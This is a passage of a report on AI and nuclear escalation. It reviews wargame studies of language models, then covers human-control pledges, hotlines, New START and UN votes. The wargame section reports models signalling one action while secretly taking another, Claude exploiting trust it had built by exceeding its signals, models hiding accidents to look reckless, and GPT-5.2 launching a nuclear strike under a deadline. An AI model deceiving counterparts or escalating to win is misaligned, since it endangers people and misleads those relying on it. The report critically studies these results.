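Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer contest that separated what each side said from what it did. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and better technology. The other had a much larger army and a leader whom the prompts described as unpredictable.

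On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but the program gave each one a score.

| Hidden score | Options |
| --- | --- |
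| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, such as moving weapons forward, a test explosion or an explicit threat |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities, and a final warning |
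| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population |

The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores. A lead of five points won the game outright, and most games ended this way.

The game ended when one side won outright, so the winner never faced retaliation. The rules treated an attack on cities as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The language models nominally had a second-strike force, but their L1, the loss from striking first in the threshold model, could be close to zero. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that he had reminded the models how devastating a nuclear war would be, but the results of each turn still showed them that escalation gained territory.

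### Whether actions matched signals

The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 matched 75 per cent, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, whereas Claude more often did more. Claude's behaviour depended heavily on how far the crisis had escalated:

| Score of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Did less than it signalled | Did more than it signalled |
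| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust while little is at stake and exploiting it later. Claude's stated reasons partly support this reading. In one game it wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation", referring to its rival's expectation of restraint. Human leaders have often done less than they threatened. Leonid Brezhnev's 1973 threat to send troops to Egypt, for example, was a bluff. An official used to such bluffs would badly misjudge a player that did more than it said.

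But some of the pattern probably comes from how Payne measured it. He counted a signal as matched if the action scored within 50 points of it. At the bottom of the ladder, a model could announce large military exercises (40), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still match. From 175 upwards, nearly all the steps are more than 50 points apart, so going one step too far usually counted as a mismatch. Sorting the results by action adds to the effect, because a model that took an action near the top had few higher options it could have announced instead.

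It is also unclear whether the signals could deter anyone. One appendix describes them as a way to communicate within a turn. But according to another appendix and the step-by-step rules, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn. If so, a signal could not influence the move the rival made at the same time. It served more as a record of honesty that the rival could check later, so the simulation tests the effects of reputation better than it tests whether an alert can stop an attack.

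The models were fairly good at reading each other's past behavior. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint. The worst errors came when a rival stopped behaving as it had before. In one game, Claude was close to winning on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

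### Threats, concessions and the scoring

After 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals and threats as well as strikes, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. After actions scoring 450 or more, the rate was 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent in an appendix. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27 per cent), about the same rate as for nuclear-level actions overall.

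Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. But he gives no figure for how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear actions, so readers cannot tell whether the threats helped, did harm or made no difference. The scoring also undermined any assurance, because a side that held back while its rival escalated lost territory, whatever the rival had promised.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose, returning forces to their original positions, made up 6.9 per cent of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than giving way, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules let a model propose a ceasefire only by stopping its own military activity that turn, without knowing whether its rival would do the same. The bargain that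 ended the Cuban missile crisis, in which each side gave something up, would have been very hard to reach under these rules.

Headlines focused on another of Payne's results, that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure includes every game in which a side took an action scoring 450 points or more. Two of those actions are threats against cities, so it may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Under Payne's scoring, a threat against cities also scored only 350 points until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave a side that wanted its threats to score in full a reason to fire one.

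These rules applied equally to all three models, so they cannot explain why the models differed. Payne's comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use he reports. When Claude played itself, the game ended in seven turns. GPT-5.2 played itself for the full 40 turns, and neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

### What a deadline changed

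In nine games the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. It crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude won six out of six games without a deadline and two out of six with one.

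In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2's written reasoning explained the change. It was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had given GPT-5.2 a strong tendency toward restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He cannot show this without access to OpenAI's training data.

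The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline. In one deadline scenario, each side was told that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, the prompt included a warning about the destruction of the regime and the line "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories around them. He does mention early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which nothing enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back, which suggests that the deadline mattered. A better test would run every scenario with and without a deadline.

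Few real crises have a last turn after which nothing counts, but leaders can believe they are about to lose a chance to act, for instance when a rival's missile launchers are preparing to leave their garrisons. In that situation, a model that looked cautious in ordinary tests might give very different advice.

Two models also responded differently to the same warning in the first-strike scenario. In one game, Claude began by pulling its forces back, writing that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. In another, Gemini treated the warning as accurate and had launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn.

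### Accidents that only one side could see

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The model learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. At 10 per cent a turn, a side that stayed at nuclear levels for ten turns had a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

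The prompts invited models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none did. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless. Opponents attributed the unexpected escalation to the other side's character or plans, much as Robert Jervis said human leaders do. In 1962, Nikita Khrushchev at least complained to President Kennedy about the stray American U-2, which gave Kennedy a chance to explain.

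The accident rule accounts for two of the three all-out nuclear attacks:

- Gemini chose its attack deliberately.
- GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and the program moved it up one step to an attack on cities.
- GPT-5.2 chose several strikes on military targets, and the program moved it up three steps to the same result.

Payne says this plainly, but he also cites the two GPT-5.2 cases as evidence that the model was "willing to reach 1000". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this and points out that accidents could only make an action more severe. Payne also presents the third attack as an example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, because it signalled 725 and its recorded action was 1,000. But the model had chosen 725, as it signalled, and an accident raised the action to 1,000. If Payne's other figures also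 count accidents as the models' choices, they overstate how often the models deceived each other.

An accident in Payne's game could itself destroy a country, whereas during the real alerts somebody still had to decide how to respond to one.

### The same model in other tests

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI tested eight models with single questions. The benchmark used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation questions, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in random order.

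The share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Every model chose actual use in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never did. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question could therefore get different recommendations, one for a nuclear threat and the other for something milder.

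Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a much more one-sided situation. Each model advised a country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear strike always won the game, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or morality. Touchent tested each model in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, running each scenario 30 times per language.

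When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, the figures were 93 and 17 per cent. The language Claude was told to reason in mattered more than the language of the question. When the question was in English and its side was winning easily, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral concerns. Switching to Japanese would not restrain every model, since five of the nine launched in most runs in every language. But the results suggest that two allied governments could get different advice from the same model because their officials work in different languages.

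All three researchers tested GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare the situations while holding the model roughly constant.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it chose nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne, no early deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns against a nuclear rival | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options | Under 2% of answers |
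| Touchent | One last move, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of answers |

Part of the difference arises because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns with two decisions each, or about 31 decisions per game. If models chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of decisions, and the decisions were independent, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.98^31). That is about half of Payne's 95 per cent. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from what the tests rewarded.

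*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found something similar in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. AI players that set their own aims found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, while Payne gave players a menu, so they do not know which difference between the studies mattered. They quote Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the training data, which contains far more writing about coercion than about calming a crisis. The goals and rules more easily explain the range of results for GPT-5.2, though the training data may well influence what a model does once it has a goal.

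### Making a model more cautious

If the wording of a task can make a model escalate, it may also restrain one. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried changes that an official with no technical background could make.

Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness in its choice of words, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Having the model write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions, already rare, disappeared. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

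Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Their results come from ten simulations per change and one small model, but they show that a model's high escalation score need not be fixed. This ease of adjustment is also a weakness, because an official who wanted support for a strike could presumably get it by rewording the request. A lower score does not necessarily mean better advice. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games encouraged its rivals to push harder, as strategists who fear looking weak would predict.

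### Comparing models with people

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results cannot show whether models are more or less aggressive than human leaders. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

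*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations that also did not involve nuclear weapons. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round, and in 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, the models did little or no better than chance. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round.

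It is hard to tell how bad this is, because only one group of students played each country, and a second group might have disagreed with the first. The players were also students rather than presidents, and nobody in any of these experiments had reason to fear dying. Payne suggests that this fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Brinkmanship depends on that fear, and a model might not reproduce it.

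### Anticipating an adversary

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon should use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond. Planners already have to guess, often about situations that have never occurred. A model could draw on what is known about the adversary's leaders, aims and forces, and commanders would treat its estimate as one input among several. Peters accepts that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

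Peters imagines American conventional weapons destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The model might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. He made up these numbers as an illustration. With a careful estimate of this kind, a commander could learn of the 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation before choosing the target.

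The 12 per cent figure is hard to verify. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about a tenth of the days they give a 10 per cent chance, but there have been too few attacks on nuclear-armed states to check a model in the same way. There are fewer than 50 comparable cases, and even 50 would yield only about one nuclear response if the true rate were 2 per cent and five if it were 10 per cent. The model would still give exact figures, which could encourage automation bias.

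Models may also portray particular countries inaccurately. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This could reflect real differences in doctrine. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Other differences are harder to justify. For an informal test in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of its side's civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 on the other side. The model struck China 10 times out of 12 when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern. A planner who used Sonnet 5.5 to play China could dangerously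 underestimate how forcefully China would respond.

Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that imitated human decisions well would capture how odd individual people can be. This matters in nuclear crises, where the outcome may depend on one leader. A model of a typical Soviet officer might not have predicted Stanislav Petrov's behavior. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response until someone has documented a case for its safety that others can audit. For now, he would use such games to find where the models fail.

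Peters acknowledges that his argument depends on AI predicting an adversary better than people do. Researchers could test much of this without waiting for a nuclear crisis. They could ask models and experienced analysts to forecast what governments will do next in current disputes, record the forecasts in advance, and compare them with what happens. Past crises are less useful unless they are well disguised, because the models' training data includes their outcomes. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing models' choices with records of how governments behaved in territorial disputes from 1945 to 2015.

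A useful model would also have to give much the same forecast when an analyst asks again, changes the language or adds a deadline. Researchers could test how well it reads signals by describing an alert to it and to several groups of officials, then comparing the range of motives each considers. The most relevant experiment would give the model's advice to some officials but not others during a simulated crisis. The advice should be wrong in some runs, because a model that helps when it is right could still do great harm if officials cannot tell when to ignore it.

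## Agreements on human control and on warning the other side

A government cannot see what software a rival's officers are using in a crisis, or how much they trust it. Several nuclear states have tried to reassure each other with short, recent promises that humans will stay in control. Older agreements on missiles, bombers and exercises are a useful guide to when reassurance works, because rivals could often check what they were told.

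### Hotlines and advance notice

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev announced his final decision over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the hotline. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate carefully and think before answering.

President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the Navy was sending carrier aircraft towards it. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could also watch whether the aircraft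 did as Johnson had said.

A hotline helps only if states use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies have a hotline, but India did not warn Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge the launch. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sometimes there is also no time to call. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during an Indian BrahMos strike in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025).

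Advance notice avoids this problem because the explanation arrives before the event. The United States and Russia have several advance-notice agreements, all separate from New START, so the treaty's expiry did not end them.

| Agreement | What each side must do |
| --- | --- |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Report at once any unidentified object on its warning systems, or interference with them, that could risk nuclear war |
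| Missile launch agreement, 1988 | Give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, with the launch and impact areas |
| Exercise agreement, 1989 | Give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers |

The 1971 agreement covers tampering with warning systems, so it could matter more as AI makes cyber attacks easier. Russia gave notice of its yearly nuclear exercise in October 2022, when American officials were most worried that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

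Other pairs of countries have agreed to less. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009 but has had none with the United States, although it gave Washington some warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that it had told Russia about weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though accounts differ on how serious the alarm was. A notice can be a lie, too. In February 2022 Russia described its troops in Belarus as taking part in an exercise, and some of them then invaded Ukraine.

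### What ended with New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged lists of the missiles, launchers and bombers at each base. They also notified each other when these weapons moved between bases or changed status. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year, and at a missile base its inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

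This information helped analysts interpret what they saw. If a satellite photographed a missile leaving its base, they might know from a notice that it was going for maintenance. The treaty did not require either side to report its alert level, so the information was less useful for judging how ready the forces were on a particular day.

The two sides had stopped sharing most of the information well before the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data and notices, though it said it would still notify the United States of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty's expiry ended its limits, the legal basis for restarting inspections, and a promise not to interfere with the satellites each side used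 to check on the other. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year, but not to resume inspections.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, warns in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that both countries could now enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades. Software that counts launchers in satellite images also has to be tested against correct counts, which treaty data supplied for known bases. Without that data, each side now has to rely more on its own software but is less able to catch the software's mistakes.

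### The pledges and their wording

The best-known US pledge on AI, made in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, was to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States that year in promising "human control and involvement" for actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions.

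On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such joint statement by China and the United States. It is narrower than the Western pledges because it covers only the decision itself, while their word "informing" arguably also covers early warning and intelligence analysis.

The 2025 US defence law adds a statement of policy on AI, but it covers safeguards and the carrying out of a president's orders, not all the analysis that precedes those orders. It says what AI "should" not do but sets no penalty, and a later Congress could change it. A 2023 bill would have gone further by barring federal money for any autonomous system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

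Russia has made no equivalent pledge, and according to Su and colleagues, India, Israel and North Korea have not taken a clear official position. The closest Russia has come was in December 2024, when General Sergei Karakayev, commander of its missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology had not been fully studied. He was describing Russian practice at the time and made no commitment about later years.

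Some of the opposition to these pledges comes from countries without nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from the final version of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it was seeking other signatories. Officials from non-nuclear states had objected that promising human control might seem to legitimize the use of nuclear weapons by humans.

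### The votes at the United Nations

UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico's delegate, introducing the draft, said it proposed no new mechanism or process (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

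The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The countries voting against were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear state voted in favour.

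France and Britain therefore voted against a text that cited their own pledge with approval. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons that governments gave. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to command systems. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text dealt only with command systems, although AI creates nuclear risks elsewhere, and that it ignored differences in how much nuclear states disclose. None of these governments argued for letting a computer launch nuclear weapons, so the vote more likely shows that they do not want other countries to set rules for their command systems.

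The United States had also hardened its position, supporting a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposing its successor in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Its delegation said the 2025 text risked "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. The Assembly passed the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, and it led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

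### Talks in 2026

The nuclear powers talked more in 2026 than they had for some years, but there is little public sign that they discussed AI. The conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI's connection with nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The treaty's five recognised nuclear states met in New York in October to discuss their doctrines, but none has said publicly what they covered.

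American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that they were holding quiet talks with China, reportedly about its growing arsenal and an American allegation that it carried out a small nuclear test in 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association, according to its *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The last formal American-Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, and China declined a second one because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

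At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start expert talks, would be a significant outcome. They made the commitment, but their statement set out no steps for managing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep nuclear cuts before it will negotiate, which may mean Beijing has become more flexible.

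On 4 December, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear states boycotted the conference.

### Whether a rival can believe a pledge

A government gives up almost nothing by making a pledge, so it would probably make one even if it meant to break it. To take invented numbers, suppose country B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that country A has secretly let software launch its missiles. If A has not done this, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will give the reassurance B asks for. The more easily A could give the same reassurance if it were lying, the less B's suspicion falls.

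| Reassurance | Chance that a lying A could give it | B's suspicion afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public pledge | 80% | 17% |
| Inspectors examine a program that A has chosen | 70% | 16% |
| An inspection that usually exposes a lie | 10% | 3% |

Counting warheads on a missile came close to what the last row of the table describes, because a missile is large, cannot be copied overnight and stays where it is while inspectors examine it. Software has none of these properties, and nobody has yet proposed a way to inspect it that a nuclear state would both accept and find convincing.

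A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is fairly believable, because leaders rarely want to give up the power to decide on nuclear war. But that reluctance already made automatic launch look unlikely in most countries, so the pledge provides little new reassurance. It also doesn't restrict the uses of AI that are spreading. Kimball quotes the current commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to his command's mission of analysing data.

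A pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control would calm only some fears, even if everyone believed it. It could persuade B that A's computers will not start a war by mistake, but it would not ease the fear that A's president might order a first strike, because that would also be a human decision.

It may also be unclear what A has promised. A system with a human in the loop does nothing until a person acts, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless a person stops it. Governments have not agreed which counts as human control. If Soviet designers had not rejected the countdown version of Perimeter, its owner could have claimed that a human was in control because a leader had switched it on. Countries also define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. Su and colleagues write that in China the term refers mainly to software, while the American definition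 also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces.

Pledges are still worth having. An American officer who thought a new program broke the 2022 promise could cite the president's own policy in objecting to it. A government that broke its pledge would also look worse than one that had never made it, but only if the violation were detected. Su and colleagues, however, cite experts who think that without benchmarks such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

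### Making human control concrete

Most proposals replace the general principle with something officers would have to do or avoid. They differ in how much a rival could check.

| Proposal | What it would achieve | What a rival could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent confirmation of every warning | Fewer false alarms reach a leader | That the radars and satellites exist, but not that officers wait for both |
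| Bans on particular uses of AI | Removes the worst cases | Very little |
| Shared testing standards | Finds faults before deployment | The method, but not the results for secret systems |
| Published doctrine | Shows what officers are supposed to do | Whether exercises, budgets and later statements fit it |
| Crisis communication networks | Explain events as they happen | Whether the explanation fits what it can see |

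A rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack would probably reduce the danger most, because it could stop a false alarm whether AI, sunlight or a training tape caused it. American procedures already call for this, so a promise would be useful mainly for keeping the second check as software improves. A rival could not confirm that officers followed the rule, but each government would benefit from following it even if its rival cheated.

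Bans on particular uses of AI are hard to police. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball wants the main nuclear states to make a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. But a firebreak would be software that no rival could inspect, and an enemy might try to trigger it. Kimball's proposal that states stop planning for prompt retaliation would do more, because it would give leaders more time to decide, regardless of the software they used.

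Su and colleagues propose that nuclear states start by telling each other which features of AI systems they find destabilising. They also propose common methods for judging AI risks, at least among states that already cooperate, and reviews of nuclear safeguards that look for AI failures. States could share a test without sharing the system it is for. For example, they could agree that warning software must report low confidence when its sensors are working in unfamiliar conditions. Each government would then have some reason to think the other's engineers had looked for that fault, though it would not see the results.

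Crisis networks require the least agreement about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, has proposed one called CATALINK, which would connect the leaders of all the nuclear states and keep working when other links failed. It could also help with faked videos and calls, because a message on an authenticated line is much harder to forge than one on social media. A government could use it to say that its warning software had failed, or that it was not behind a cyber intrusion. The other side would have to judge whether to believe this, but could compare the explanation with its own evidence.

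### The case for keeping quiet

Officers who run nuclear forces have serious reasons to dislike openness. Suppose a country announces that it will launch on warning only if both satellites and radar report an attack. If each detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, both will detect about 99.8 per cent, so the rule barely reduces the chance of confirming an attack that doesn't target the sensors. But an enemy that knows the rule can concentrate on the radars. If it blinds them half the time, the country will confirm only about half of real attacks before the warheads land. American ambiguity about launching on warning makes this kind of planning harder.

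Publishing doctrine can also weaken deterrence by showing a rival how far it can safely go. This risk is greater for a small nuclear power, because an attacker might need to find only a few launchers and command posts.

Governments can publish a rule without publishing the details an attacker needs. In 2003, India announced that only a political council can authorise the use of its nuclear weapons and named the body that advises the council, but did not say where either would meet in a war. A country could similarly promise to seek independent confirmation of an attack without naming the sensors or how much evidence it requires. Unlike ambiguity about what would make a president retaliate, ambiguity about whether a computer can start a war frightens a rival without giving it a way to stay safe, unless the aim is to threaten automatic retaliation.

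The reply is much stronger for countries with secure forces. An American president whose radars were blinded could still wait, because the United States has submarines at sea. A country that expects to lose most of its missiles in the first strike cannot safely wait, so the confirmation rule would put it at a real disadvantage. Such a country is also the most likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rivals would therefore gain most from knowing its procedures, but they are least likely to learn them unless they first make its forces less vulnerable, for instance by limiting the weapons and sensors aimed at those forces.
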